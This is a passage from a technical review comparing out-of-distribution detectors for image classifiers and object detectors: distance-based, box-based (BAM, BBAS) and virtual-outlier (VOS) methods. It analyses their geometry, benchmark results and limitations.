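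No training vector is close to a corner of the box, where all 1,024 features are at a limit. The 1,000 training vectors set the box's 2,048 limits, so each vector is at a limit in about two features on average.

The box accepts unusual combinations of individually unremarkable values, even away from its corners. For example, it accepts a vector with a value of 2 in every feature, which lies 64 from the mean. About 2% of training vectors exceed 2 in any given feature, but a valid vector practically never has values that high in all of them.

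Correlations between features make this worse. Take two features with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean is 4.2 for (2, 2) and 80 for (2, −2). A box that runs from −3.24 to 3.24 on each feature accepts both points.

The comparison so far favours the distance detector in one respect, because the tight box accepts only about 13% of new valid vectors. To accept 95%, the box needs limits of about ±4.06, which put its corners at a distance of about 130. The two detectors then raise false alarms equally often, but the box has more than 10²⁸⁰ times the volume of the ellipsoid. This ratio is a poor measure of how many OOD inputs a box monitor misses, since OOD features don't spread evenly through the space.

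The distance detector, in turn, can miss an extreme value in a single feature. Its threshold on the squared distance is about 1,100, and a typical valid vector has a squared distance of 1,024. If one feature of such a vector moves 8 standard deviations from its mean, the squared distance rises to only about 1,087, so the detector still accepts the vector. The enlarged box rejects it because its limit is 4.06 standard deviations. A box is therefore better than the distance at detecting extreme values in a few features, but worse at detecting moderate deviations in many.

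Neither detector sets a minimum distance from the class mean, so both accept a vector at the mean itself, even though typical training vectors lie at a distance of 32 from it.

### Clustering and testing the corners

Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a vector inside a box may not belong to the same class as the training vectors around it. They address this with clustering and also suggest running a second OOD detector in parallel. They tried combining the boxes with a confidence threshold but found no combination that was clearly better.

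Clustering leaves out the gaps between groups of training vectors, and it can also make the boxes follow a correlation. Several small boxes along the diagonal of the two correlated features would contain (2, 2) but not (2, −2).

Splitting the vectors into clusters, each with its own box, helps less when 1,024 independent features form one round cloud, because there are no gaps for the boxes to leave out. If a cluster of 100 of the 1,000 vectors keeps most of the original spread, the corners of its box are still about 80 from the mean. The smallest clusters in the *BAM* experiments also contain 100 vectors. A new valid vector would violate about 20 of such a box's limits on average, so the small boxes need more enlargement than a single large one, and enlarging them moves their corners back out.

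Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*, developed a way to find the emptiest corners and test the network there. They define a corner as a small region in which every feature lies within a margin δ of its lower or upper limit. A corner is "supported" if it contains at least one training vector. A monitor with k boxes and d features has k · 2^d corners. With 40 features, each box has about 1.1 trillion corners, and the 60,000 MNIST training images can support at most 60,000 of them.

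Listing the unsupported corners one by one would take too long, so the method encodes each feature as a short string of bits. With three bits, 000 means the value is near the lower limit, 111 means it is near the upper limit, and 001 and 011 represent the two halves of the range between. A corner therefore contains only 000 and 111 blocks. A binary decision diagram, the structure used by the earlier on/off monitors, stores the strings of all training vectors. Subtracting this set from the set of all corners leaves the unsupported ones.

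The method then discards corners close to the training data. It measures closeness by Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings differ. In an example with two features, a training vector has the string 011000. The corner 111000 differs from it in one position, so the method discards it. The corner 000111 differs from every training string in at least two positions, so the method keeps it. If the monitor has several boxes, the method also discards a corner that lies well inside another box.

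Cheng and colleagues tested a digit classifier on 1,000 unsupported corners that differed from every training string in more than three positions. They drew ten feature vectors from each corner and passed them through the rest of the network, which gave many of them high confidence. Adding a confidence threshold to the box monitor would not have caught those vectors.

They then retrained only the layers after the monitored one, using the original feature vectors and the vectors from the corners. For the corner vectors, the target probability was one tenth for every digit. The boxes remained valid because the earlier layers, which produce the features, did not change. After retraining, the network's confidence on the corner vectors was about 0.1. Test accuracy hardly changed, going from 98.8% to 98.84%, and training accuracy fell from 99.34% to 99.24%.

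Like VOS, this method trains the network on artificial feature vectors, but it takes them from the corners of a box instead of the tail of a Gaussian. The box monitor still accepts these vectors, so rejecting them requires a second check on confidence. The result covers only 1,000 of about a trillion corners and doesn't establish that the network's confidence is low at the others.

It's also unclear whether real images ever produce such features. Cheng and colleagues first tried to assemble a new image from the parts of an image that push each neuron to its highest or lowest value. This failed because, on a 20 km/h sign, the parts responsible for high values overlapped considerably with those for low values.

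Cheng and colleagues had some success with a second approach, which adjusts the pixels of a training image to bring its features closer to a chosen corner and make the network misclassify it. The features of one altered image of a 1 landed in a corner, and the network classified it as a 4. Such images were hard to find when the margins were narrow. They point out that only formal verification could prove that no image reaches a given corner, and they propose adding more boxes to exclude corners that turn out to be unrealistic.

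### Where virtual outliers lie

The virtual outliers of VOS lie far from the corners of a box. With 1,024 features, their distance from the mean is about 35, only about 8% more than the 32 of a typical draw. Du and colleagues plotted the virtual outliers for the class "person" in a two-dimensional projection and describe them as near the class boundary, which fits this calculation.

A virtual outlier has a squared distance of about 1,200, so the Mahalanobis detector with a threshold of 1,100 rejects it. The box with limits at ±4.06 would accept about five out of six virtual outliers, because they deviate in random directions and hardly any single feature is extreme. VOS therefore trains the network to reject many vectors that a box monitor would accept.

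The small difference in distance also makes the training task hard. With 20 classes, the energy depends on at most 20 weighted sums of the 1,024 features. The virtual outliers vary only about 8% more than real objects in every direction, so their sums do too. If the features followed the fitted Gaussians, no output layer could separate the two groups well. Changing the earlier layers wouldn't help either, because VOS fits new Gaussians to the new features.

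Since VOS improved detection in experiments, it probably benefits from the ways real features differ from the fitted Gaussians, even though it assumes Gaussian features. For example, virtual outliers can have negative values, which ReLU features never have. The experiments do not isolate the effect of this difference.

### Energy far from the training data

Training with virtual outliers doesn't directly constrain how the detector scores vectors much farther out than those outliers, because VOS generates none there. Whether the detector accepts such vectors depends on the values the weighted energy E takes in that region.

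In VOS, each class score is a linear function of the features. The logarithm of a weighted sum of exponentials of linear functions is convex if the weights are positive, so the energy, with its minus sign, is concave. This means that the energy halfway between two vectors is never lower than the average of their energies. For a class mean μ and two vectors on opposite sides of it, at equal distances,

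E(μ) ≥ ½ · ( E(μ + u) + E(μ − u) )

At least one of the two outliers therefore has an energy no higher than the mean's. Both are equally probable under the Gaussian, so either could serve as a virtual outlier. If the detector's familiarity score falls as energy rises, one of them must score at least as high as the class mean. Training cannot prevent this while the output layer is linear.

The same argument applies at any distance. Every straight line through the class mean has at least one side on which the energy never exceeds its value at the mean. A detector that accepts the mean therefore accepts everything on that side, so its accepted region is unbounded.

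For example, suppose a network has one feature z and two classes with scores z and −z, and the class means are at 5 and −5. The energy is about −5 at either mean. Outliers at 2 and 8 are equally far from the mean at 5, but their energies are about −2 and −8. An energy detector with a threshold of −4 rejects the outlier at 2 but accepts the one at 8, which has lower energy than the mean. It rejects only values of z between about −4 and 4. A box or a Gaussian fitted to the two classes would also reject values far beyond 5 and −5.

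This argument requires non-negative weights. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.vos*, a library version based partly on the original VOS code, ensures this by passing the weights through a ReLU. A weight of zero only removes its class from the sum.

#### The learned function

The condition that familiarity falls as energy rises may not hold for VOS in object detection. There, VOS applies a small network, φ, to the energy, and φ can rise in one range and fall in another. For example, it could learn to accept only energies between −12 and −4. In the one-feature case, the detector would then accept only values about 4 to 12 away from zero in either direction, so the accepted region would be bounded.

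Simpler versions of VOS don't allow this. The setup that pytorch-ood suggests makes φ a linear function of the energy, so it can't switch between rising and falling. The command that Du and colleagues published for evaluating their image classifiers scores inputs by energy. It is still unclear whether the learned φ in their object detectors always rises with energy.

Even an unusual φ can't bound the region when there are more features than classes, because some directions leave every class score unchanged. *FEVER-OOD* (2024) calls these directions the null space of the output layer and treats them as a vulnerability of the energy score. With 1,024 features and 20 classes, at least 1,004 of them are independent. If the detector accepts a vector, it also accepts every point on the line through that vector in any of these directions.

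#### Features the network can produce

An unbounded region causes missed detections only if real inputs have features in its distant parts. ReLU features can't be negative, so many of the lines just described soon leave the range of possible values. The region is still unbounded for a detector that treats lower energy as more familiar, provided some class has a positive weight on some feature. Raising that feature alone eventually lowers the energy without limit, and the features stay non-negative throughout.

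Pixel values are bounded, so features are too, and the features of real photographs may never get near the distant parts of the accepted region. The argument shows that VOS is not guaranteed to reject a vector that is far from the training data, but it doesn't show how often this matters in practice.

A finite set of boxes has this guarantee, and so does the plain Mahalanobis distance. *Mahalanobis++* gives it up by ignoring a vector's length.

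### Does VOS enclose the data in a convex shape?

*BAM* claims a theoretical advantage over VOS because VOS describes in-distribution data with a convex shape, while a union of boxes can be non-convex. A region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. *BAM* illustrates the claim with a "pedestrian" class whose features form several clusters and a "car" class whose single cluster isn't round.

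The claim is correct for the Gaussian that VOS fits to each class during training. The vectors whose density exceeds a given threshold form an ellipsoid, which is convex, so it also covers gaps between clusters, as with the pedestrians. But the covariance can stretch the ellipsoid in any direction, so the "car" example is a weaker objection than the "pedestrian" one.

The claim is wrong about the rule that VOS applies at run time, which uses the energy and not the ellipsoids. If familiarity falls as energy rises, the detector rejects all vectors with an energy above some threshold. The energy is concave, so these rejected vectors form a convex set, and the detector accepts everything outside it. In the one-feature example, it accepts values below about −4 and above about 4 but not the values in between, so the accepted region is not convex. If φ is not monotonic, the region can be more complicated.

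Even a detector that uses the ellipsoids at run time can accept a non-convex region overall. In the nine-vector example, the Mahalanobis detector accepts an ellipse around each mean and rejects (0.20, 0.40), which lies between them. But its region for a single class is convex, so a union of boxes is more flexible because it can leave gaps within a class.

BAM also cites VOS's weaker performance in transformer-based object detectors as evidence for its argument. But changing the architecture changes the features and the training as well as the shape of the accepted region, so this doesn't show that convexity is the cause. A lower FPR95 for BAM than for VOS on the same architecture wouldn't show it either, because VOS retrains the network and BAM doesn't.

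## What the direct comparisons show

The available experiments compare distances, virtual outliers (VOS) and boxes only in pairs, on different networks and images. The most direct test of boxes against VOS comes from BAM, the box monitor for object detectors. Another group ran a distance detector on the benchmark that VOS introduced. The paper on BBAS, which counts violated intervals, compares boxes with distances on image classifiers.

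### Boxes against VOS

*BAM* compares the two methods on Faster R-CNN with three backbones (the layers that turn the image into a map of features). It trains the networks on BDD-100k and on KITTI. The OOD images come from COCO and OpenImages, as in the VOS experiments, and from PASCAL-VOC, after manual removal of images with known objects. The table gives FPR95 in percent for COCO, OpenImages and PASCAL-VOC, in that order.

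| Training data | Backbone | VOS | BAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD-100k | ResNet-50 | 48.9 / 41.9 / 53.6 | 37.8 / 31.3 / 47.6 |
| BDD-100k | ResNet-101 | 37.3 / 21.3 / 45.7 | 23.4 / 8.5 / 32.5 |
| BDD-100k | RegNetX | 42.9 / 34.2 / 46.8 | 38.9 / 26.7 / 47.7 |
| KITTI | ResNet-50 | 16.0 / 7.5 / 19.0 | 3.7 / 1.6 / 5.2 |
| KITTI | ResNet-101 | 6.1 / 2.4 / 14.5 | 4.2 / 2.5 / 9.0 |
| KITTI | RegNetX | 12.5 / 5.5 / 14.9 | 7.5 / 5.1 / 9.9 |

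BAM has the lower FPR95 in 16 of the 18 comparisons. On average, it accepts 32.7% of unknown objects on BDD-100k, compared with 41.4% for VOS, and 5.4% on KITTI, compared with 10.9% for VOS.

The paper claims a margin of more than 10% in 14 comparisons. This margin is relative to the VOS result, so a fall from 12.5% to 7.5% counts as 40%. Only seven of the differences exceed ten percentage points.

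The result doesn't depend much on cluster size. BAM beat VOS at every target size between 100 and 300 vectors per cluster. The choice of layer matters more. On KITTI, BAM's developers also built monitors on the layer before the usual one. With RegNetX, this raised FPR95 on OpenImages from 5.1% to 7.3%, which is worse than VOS's 5.5%. The usual layer did better in four of the six comparisons they show, although they describe it as the weaker choice.

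### Checking BAM's lead

Four of the 18 comparisons repeat tests that Du and colleagues had already run with VOS on BDD-100k. The two papers report quite different results for it (FPR95 in percent):

| Backbone and OOD data | VOS, original paper | VOS, BAM paper | BAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, COCO | 44.3 | 48.9 | 37.8 |
| ResNet-50, OpenImages | 35.5 | 41.9 | 31.3 |
| RegNetX, COCO | 36.6 | 42.9 | 38.9 |
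| RegNetX, OpenImages | 27.2 | 34.2 | 26.7 |

BAM's average lead over these four tests is 8.3 points against the BAM paper's own version of VOS, but only 2.3 points against the original VOS results. Against those original results, BAM is still clearly ahead with ResNet-50, but with RegNetX it is 2.3 points worse on COCO and half a point better on OpenImages. That half-point lead is smaller than the standard deviation of 1.3 points that Du and colleagues report for VOS.

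The two sets of VOS results differ by 4.7 to 6.9 points, while the standard deviations over three runs in the original paper are 0.9 to 2.0, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Poor training in general doesn't explain it well either, because BAM's networks reach a mean average precision of 31.5 with ResNet-50 and 32.7 with RegNetX, almost the same as the 31.3 and 32.5 of the original VOS networks. However, BAM reports only one figure per backbone and doesn't specify whether it is for the VOS network or the ordinary one.

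VOS's settings are a more likely cause, given how strongly they affected its results in the original experiments. BAM doesn't list the ones it used. The other 14 comparisons have no counterpart in the original paper. They include all those with ResNet-101, where BAM has its largest lead on BDD-100k, and all those on KITTI. BAM also reports a single result for each test and doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

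#### Which images enlarged the boxes?

BAM enlarges its boxes until they accept 95% of ID objects, but the paper doesn't specify which images these objects come from. They can't be the images used to build the boxes, because a tight box already contains every vector in its cluster. They could be a separate validation set or the ID test images used to compute FPR95.

Using the test images to enlarge the boxes would favour BAM. VOS also needs test data to set its threshold for FPR95, but that threshold is a single number. Enlarging a box can move any of its 2,048 limits, each just far enough to admit a particular vector. Boxes fitted to 95% of one set of ID objects would probably accept fewer than 95% of a new set. The boxes would then be too small, and BAM's FPR95 would be too low. Testing on ID images not used to enlarge the boxes would settle this.

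#### Different networks find different objects

An ordinary network and one trained on virtual outliers don't find the same unknown objects, and FPR95 covers only the ones each network finds. Suppose one network draws boxes around 100 unknown objects and its OOD detector accepts 38 of them as known. Another draws boxes around 60 and accepts 30. The first network has the better FPR95, 38% against 50%, even though it accepts eight more unknown objects as known.

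In the original experiments, VOS changed how many boxes the network drew around OOD objects. But BAM gives neither the number of unknown objects found nor the number accepted, so its results can't show which system makes fewer errors per image.

BAM's evidence supports the claim that one can get results close to those of VOS, and often better, without retraining, but it doesn't show that retraining is pointless. The original VOS results with RegNetX are about as good as BAM's. The two methods could also be combined by using a box monitor to record the features of a network trained with virtual outliers, though BAM's developers didn't test this.

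### Time and memory

BAM's main practical advantage is that it doesn't change the trained network. Its developers point out that a manufacturer may not be permitted to make such changes. VOS, by contrast, has to train the network, and with the ten classes of BDD-100k it draws 100,000 artificial vectors of 1,024 numbers in every iteration that uses outliers.

After training, however, BAM needs more storage than VOS. VOS adds only the class weights and a small function of the energy, a few thousand numbers at most. BAM has to store its boxes, and it allows up to 10,000 per class and used up to about 8,000. The 7,000 boxes for cars in BDD-100k alone take about 57 MB with 32-bit numbers.

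Checking one region against all 7,000 boxes takes up to 14 million comparisons, so checking 1,000 regions takes up to 14 billion. On the graphics card used in BAM's tests, these checks lowered the processing speed from 11.7 to 10.6 images a second. The paper's introduction gives an overhead of 1.65%, but the overhead was about 11% in this test and 0.7% in the one on KITTI.

Building the monitor also takes computation that the published timings leave out. With 100 vectors per cluster, 7,000 boxes require 700,000 training vectors. Each round of ordinary k-means compares every vector with every cluster centre, which takes about five trillion multiplications. An engineer has to run the clustering once per class, and again whenever the network changes.

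### A distance detector against VOS

Du and colleagues found the Mahalanobis distance almost useless on PASCAL-VOC. A later distance detector, PLUM (Lee and colleagues, 2026), reverses that result on the same benchmark without retraining. It uses features from a different layer and compares them with a different set of ID objects. The table gives AUROC in percent for Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50, listing COCO before OpenImages.

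| Training data | Mahalanobis, as tested by Du and colleagues | VOS | PLUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC | 59.3 / 57.4 | 88.7 / 85.2 | 91.5 / 94.5 |
| BDD-100k | 84.9 / 86.9 | 86.9 / 88.5 | 95.1 / 97.5 |

PLUM takes its features from the last stage of the backbone, before the layers used only to find and classify objects of known classes. Lee and colleagues argue that training does not require these later layers to keep information about unknown objects. PLUM averages the 2,048 features over each object's region and measures the normalised Mahalanobis distance from that average to the nearest class mean.

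It then ranks this distance only among ID objects of similar size that match the object in whether they touch the image border. Four size levels and two border conditions give eight groups. In the paper's simple example of why this helps, small ID objects have an average distance of 10 and large ones 0, both with a variance of 1, and unknown objects of either size lie 2 farther out. Among objects of the same size, an unknown object has a larger distance than an ID object in 92% of pairs, which is an AUROC of 92%. If the detector mixes the sizes, AUROC falls to 71%, because small objects nearly always have larger distances than large ones, known or not.

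The ranking also controls false alarms in each group. If a new ID object is exchangeable with the n stored ones, its rank is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 positions, so a threshold at 5% rejects at most 5% of ID objects in that group. Lee and colleagues caution that stored objects from training images need not be exchangeable with new ones.

These results weaken BAM's argument that one Gaussian per class describes objects badly. PLUM also fits a single Gaussian per class, and it has a higher AUROC than VOS in all four tests. The layer and the comparison group probably explain much of the earlier failure. BAM doesn't report AUROC, so we can't tell from these figures whether PLUM or BAM detects more.

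### What the OOD images contain

All of these results depend on the OOD images containing no known objects. Du and colleagues checked their images by hand, but a person can miss a pedestrian in the background that the network detects. The benchmark counts that pedestrian as OOD, so a detector that correctly accepts it gets a worse score.

Lee and colleagues cite later analyses of the benchmark that looked for such errors. In one, a 2025 study of YOLO object detectors, He, Wu, Cheng and colleagues, who also worked on BAM, counted the known objects in the OOD sets. Another removed the overlap between known classes and OOD objects and added other measures.

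The effect on FPR95 is easy to calculate. Let q be the share of supposed OOD objects that belong to known classes, A the share of these that the detector accepts, and F its true rate of missed detections. The measured rate is then

measured FPR95 = (1 − q) · F + q · A

If q is 10%, A is 95% and F is 30%, the measured rate is 36.5%. With the same q and A, a second detector with a true rate of 40% would have a measured rate of 45.5%. The errors make both detectors look worse, but they don't change the order, and they shrink the gap only from 10 points to 9.

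The ranking is less reliable if the detectors treat the known objects differently. A box monitor may reject an ordinary car because the photograph looks unlike the driving scenes in its training data, and the benchmark would count this false alarm as a correct detection. If the first detector accepted only 60% of the known objects in the OOD images, its measured rate would be 33.0%, and its lead would grow to 12.5 points.

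Very good results therefore mean either that these OOD sets contain almost no known objects or that the detectors also reject known objects that come from another dataset. If BAM accepts 95% of known objects wherever they appear, its FPR95 of 1.6% on KITTI with OpenImages means that at most 1.7% of the supposed OOD objects can be known ones. PLUM's AUROC of 97.5% similarly gives a limit of 5%, because known objects that look like ID objects contribute only 50% to the average.

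#### Recognising the dataset instead of the object

The second explanation is plausible because the ID and OOD images in this benchmark come from different collections, so they differ in scene, camera and photographic style as well as in their objects. Most of the OOD objects in BAM's PASCAL-VOC set also can't look much like traffic, because removing people, cars, bicycles, buses, motorbikes and trains from the 20 classes leaves things rarely found on roads, such as sofas, bottles and cats.

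Lee and colleagues propose testing for this with image regions that contain no object. A detector that relies only on the object should score these regions alike, whichever dataset they come from, so AUROC between ID and OOD backgrounds should be 50%. Any other value means the detector uses something besides the object. Their own detector has this problem too, since the features inside an object's region also depend on pixels outside it. Neither BAM nor the main VOS experiments include this check.

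A stronger test takes known and unknown objects from the same dataset. Lee and colleagues cite an analysis that did this with COCO and found that VOS lost most of its advantage. BAM hasn't been tested this way, so its lead over VOS may not hold for unknown objects in ordinary street scenes, where the camera and surroundings are the same as for known objects.

### Boxes against distances on classifiers

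Image classifiers allow a cleaner comparison, because every detector can score the same images with the same network. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* uses OpenOOD, a public benchmark that supplies trained networks and test sets. OpenOOD separates "near" OOD images, which resemble the training data, from "far" ones, such as handwritten digits shown to a classifier trained on photographs.

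The table gives average FPR95 in percent, with far OOD first and near OOD second. The nearest-neighbour detector stores the training vectors themselves and uses the distance from a new vector to the closest ones. The first BBAS column is for scores based on the predicted class alone, and the second is for scores based on all classes. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Training data | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | BBAS, predicted class | BBAS, all classes |
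|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32.2 / 49.9 | 25.4 / 38.9 | 24.3 / 34.0 | 20.0 / 34.2 | 20.1 / 34.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.3 / 83.5 | 52.8 / 55.5 | 53.7 / 61.2 | 41.4 / 60.7 | 42.2 / 58.2 |
| ImageNet-200 | 61.7 / 79.1 | 32.5 / 54.0 | 27.3 / 60.2 | 33.0 / 64.1 | 22.5 / 58.4 |
| ImageNet | 62.9 / 85.5 | 40.9 / 65.0 | 34.1 / 70.9 | 34.8 / 71.9 | 22.4 / 66.2 |

On far OOD images, BBAS with all classes beats every distance method on all four datasets. Averaging over classes makes little difference with ten classes but helps a lot on ImageNet, where the network often spreads its predictions across similar classes.

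On near OOD images, the relative Mahalanobis distance has a lower FPR95 than any version of BBAS on three of the four datasets. The paper still ranks BBAS first among distance-based methods for near OOD, which is correct by AUROC. But on the two CIFAR datasets, BBAS leads in AUROC by only about 0.1 points, no more than the spread between runs.

#### Boxes or extra layers?

BBAS uses intermediate layers as well as the last one, while the nearest-neighbour method and the basic Mahalanobis distance usually use only the last. The paper also tests BBAS with only the last layer, which helps to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the extra layers. In that test, BBAS had an AUROC of 83.5% on far OOD images for CIFAR-100, close to the 82.9% of the relative distance and the 82.4% of nearest neighbours. Adding two convolutional layers raised it to 88.0%. On CIFAR-10, BBAS with only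 the last layer reached 92.5%, slightly below nearest neighbours at 93.0%.

Most of the lead on far OOD images therefore comes from the extra layers. On near OOD images, they lowered AUROC for CIFAR-100 from 79.6% to 77.5%. Early layers respond to textures and edges, which help to recognise a digit or a texture image but are similar in photographs of different animals.

Distance-based detectors can also use several layers, but with even more uneven results. With the CIFAR-100 network, a multi-layer Mahalanobis detector accepted only 2.8% of handwritten digits but 96.6% of scene photographs, where its AUROC was 42.3%, worse than guessing. BBAS is steadier but also varies by type of image. With the same network, it accepted 33.9% of house numbers and 33.4% of textures, while the relative distance accepted 51.7% and 54.0%. BBAS did worse than the relative distance on scenes, accepting 59.6%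 against 53.6%.

The comparison with the plain Mahalanobis distance is also weaker than it looks, because BBAS normalises most of its features and the paper has no normalised Mahalanobis baseline. The paper also has no results for VOS or BAM.

#### What BBAS costs

For CIFAR-100, building the boxes took 60 seconds, with 46 spent running the training images through the network and 14 on clustering. Scoring the test data took 0.8 seconds, in addition to 4 seconds to run the network.

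BBAS uses modestly less memory than nearest neighbours on this dataset. With 500 training images per class, it makes 22 boxes for each of the 100 classes. If the two convolutional layers have 512 features each, as in a standard ResNet-18, each box has a lower and an upper limit for 3,584 quantities, and the monitor stores about 16 million numbers. Nearest neighbours stores all 50,000 training vectors of 512 features, which is about 26 million numbers. The Mahalanobis detector stores about 0.3 million. The number of boxes grows with the square root of the number of training images, so BBAS saves more memory over nearest neighbours on larger datasets.

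### Networks and training change the ranking

A detector's rank on one network doesn't reliably predict its rank on another. On ImageNet with far OOD images, the plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 74.3% on a ResNet-50 and 92.6% on a vision transformer (ViT). BBAS with all classes was much better on the ResNet-50, with 95.1%, but slightly worse on the ViT, with 92.0%. With near OOD images, the order on the ViT reversed, with BBAS at 82.3% and the Mahalanobis distance at 79.0%.

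Methods outside the three families vary even more. ASH, which removes or rescales some of the network's activations before scoring, accepted only 19.5% of far OOD images on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10 it accepted 79.0%, more than any other detector in the main comparison.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier studied this variation by testing 22 detectors on networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet. They trained VGG-13 convolutional networks in three ways and fine-tuned ViTs, with five training runs for each combination. In each setting, they ranked the detectors and identified a top group that they couldn't reliably tell apart from the winner.

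The OOD datasets were sorted into near, middle and far by how similar their images are to the training images in CLIP's feature space. The sorting depends on the training data. Photographs of house numbers, for example, are at a middle distance from CIFAR but far from TinyImageNet.

For VGG-13, the energy score and the largest class score did best on near OOD data. As the OOD data became less similar to the training data, the best detectors became those based on class prototypes or distances to decision boundaries. For the ViTs, which showed no such shift, detectors that measure how poorly a feature vector fits the main directions of variation in the training data were in the top group at every distance.

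Results for the Mahalanobis distance show that a single benchmark is weak evidence of how well a detector works. Normalising the features improved the distance in 93% of the VGG-13 tests and 61% of the ViT tests, but the normalised version rarely reached a top group on these smaller datasets. In a further test on 47 ImageNet networks, the normalised version was the best detector in 34% of cases, more often than any other, while the plain distance was best in 6%.

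Training the same architecture differently can change which detectors do best. When networks were trained with Deep Gamblers, one of the three training methods, which lets a network decline to answer for a penalty, the plain Mahalanobis distance joined the top group on some far OOD data. Prototype and boundary methods otherwise did best on such data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also cite an experiment by Krumpl and colleagues in which none of 21 detectors was best for all 56 differently trained versions of ResNet-50.

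The choice of measure had a smaller effect. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier mainly used a measure that averages the errors among accepted inputs over all thresholds. When they switched to FPR95, the previous winner stayed in the top group in 83% of 48 settings. However, the top groups were also larger, because FPR95 separated the detectors less clearly.

The shortlists predicted from neural collapse don't remove the need to test. They worked between VGG-13 and ResNet-18, two related convolutional designs, but on fine-tuned ViTs and the 47 ImageNet networks a random shortlist of the same length did about as well. The study covers only classifiers and tests neither VOS nor box monitors, so it doesn't show which networks would suit BAM. But its findings make it risky to generalise from BAM's results, which come from three convolutional backbones in a single type of object detector.

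## Unfamiliar inputs that pass because their features look ordinary

A detector that does badly on one network may do well on another, but some unfamiliar inputs get past every detector. Distances, boxes and the energy score are all computed from the feature vector, so none of them can distinguish an unknown object from a known one that produces the same features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, conclude that the whole approach is misdirected. They argue that a distance detector tests whether an input's features are far from the training features, which is different from testing whether the input comes from a different distribution.

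A detector can miss an unknown class for two reasons. The class's features may coincide with those of a known class, so the information needed to tell them apart is missing. Or the features may contain that information, but variation unrelated to the unknown class obscures it.

### When dogs have the features of cats

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), and it classified 95% of test images correctly. When they then showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats' in a two-dimensional projection. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

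Training favors features that help separate the training classes, so a network may not learn the features that would distinguish an unfamiliar input. Suppose a network's features record only whether an image shows fur and whether it shows wings. Cats are then at (1, 0), airplanes at (0, 1) and trucks at (0, 0), which is enough to classify all three perfectly. A dog is also at (1, 0). The shape of its muzzle would distinguish it from a cat, but learning that feature wouldn't lower the training loss, because the training data contain no dogs. Neural collapse worsens the problem by shrinking the differences that remain within a class.

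A network can mistake an unknown object for a known one even when the two look different to a person. Li and colleagues also trained a small network to tell cars from trucks. It labelled many dogs as trucks, and its confidence scores for them had almost the same distribution as its scores for real trucks.

A simple bound shows what such overlap costs. Let T be the largest difference between the probabilities that the ID and OOD features assign to any one region of the feature space. T is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For any detector that accepts 95% of ID inputs,

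share of OOD inputs accepted ≥ 0.95 − T

If T is 0.3, every detector that reads these features misses at least 65% of the OOD inputs, whatever the shape of its boundary.

AUROC can be high despite this failure. Suppose the known classes are cats, airplanes and trucks, with equally many images of each, and the unfamiliar images are dogs with the same features as cats. If the detector ranks all cats as more unusual than airplanes and trucks, AUROC is 83%, even though the detector can't distinguish dogs from cats.

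The dog experiment doesn't measure T, however. A two-dimensional projection can't show differences in the other dimensions, and a low AUROC could also mean that the distance misses a difference the features contain.

### Splitting the error on ImageNet

To separate the two failures, Li and colleagues took features from two ResNets and two ViTs trained on ImageNet. The OOD images were textures, nature photographs from iNaturalist, and photographs from ImageNet-OOD, which uses classes from a larger ImageNet collection that don't overlap with the 1,000 training classes.

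Researchers trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", to separate in-distribution (ID) from out-of-distribution (OOD) features, and tested it on held-out images. The oracle learned from OOD examples, which a real detector never has, so they treated its remaining error as error that no feature-based detector can remove.

They then looked for the features that matter. They computed principal components from the ID and OOD features together and kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. If the plain distance has an AUROC of A, the distance with selected components A_s and the oracle A_o, the error splits into three parts:

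100% − A = (100% − A_o) + (A_s − A) + (A_o − A_s)

The first part is the error from indistinguishable features, the second is from irrelevant features, and the third is the remaining error. For example, if A is 75%, A_s is 87% and A_o is 90%, the total error of 25 points splits into 10, 12 and 3.

Selecting components raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average across the four networks. For the two ViTs, it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle, so irrelevant features cause almost all of the error that could be removed by using the same features better. On the harder OOD sets, even the oracle could not clearly separate in-distribution inputs from OOD ones.

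Larger networks reduce the problem slowly. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on 12 networks, up to ViT-G/14, a very large transformer pretrained on unlabeled images with DINOv2. On ImageNet-OOD, indistinguishable features still lowered this network's AUROC by more than 5 points. For every network, the best of six detectors, including the plain and relative Mahalanobis distances and energy, stayed below the oracle. The overall improvement was still large, as plain confidence accepted 83.2% of ImageNet-OOD images with a ResNet-18 and 56.2% with ViT-G/14.

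The oracle is linear, so a nonlinear detector could remove some of the error that the oracle is claimed to show is unavoidable. Suppose a single feature has values near −5 and 5 for two known classes and near 0 for unknown objects. No linear classifier can separate known from unknown objects using this feature, but the distance to the nearest class mean separates them perfectly. The oracle also uses only the last layer before the output, and PLUM's results on object detection suggest that an earlier layer can contain information that the last one has lost.

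### How irrelevant features drown out a difference

A distance can miss a difference that the features contain. Suppose there are 1,024 independent Gaussian features, each with variance 1, and unknown objects have the same distribution as ID inputs except for a shift of 4 standard deviations in one feature. That feature alone would give an AUROC of 99.5%. The shift adds 16 to the squared distance on average, but the squared distance of ID inputs already has a standard deviation of about 45, so the AUROC for the full distance is only about 60%. Keeping only 32 features, including the shifted one, would raise it to 88%.

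A box monitor is better than the distance at catching a large deviation in a single feature, so it would reject more of these unknown objects. With both set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, the box monitor would reject about half of them and the distance about a tenth.

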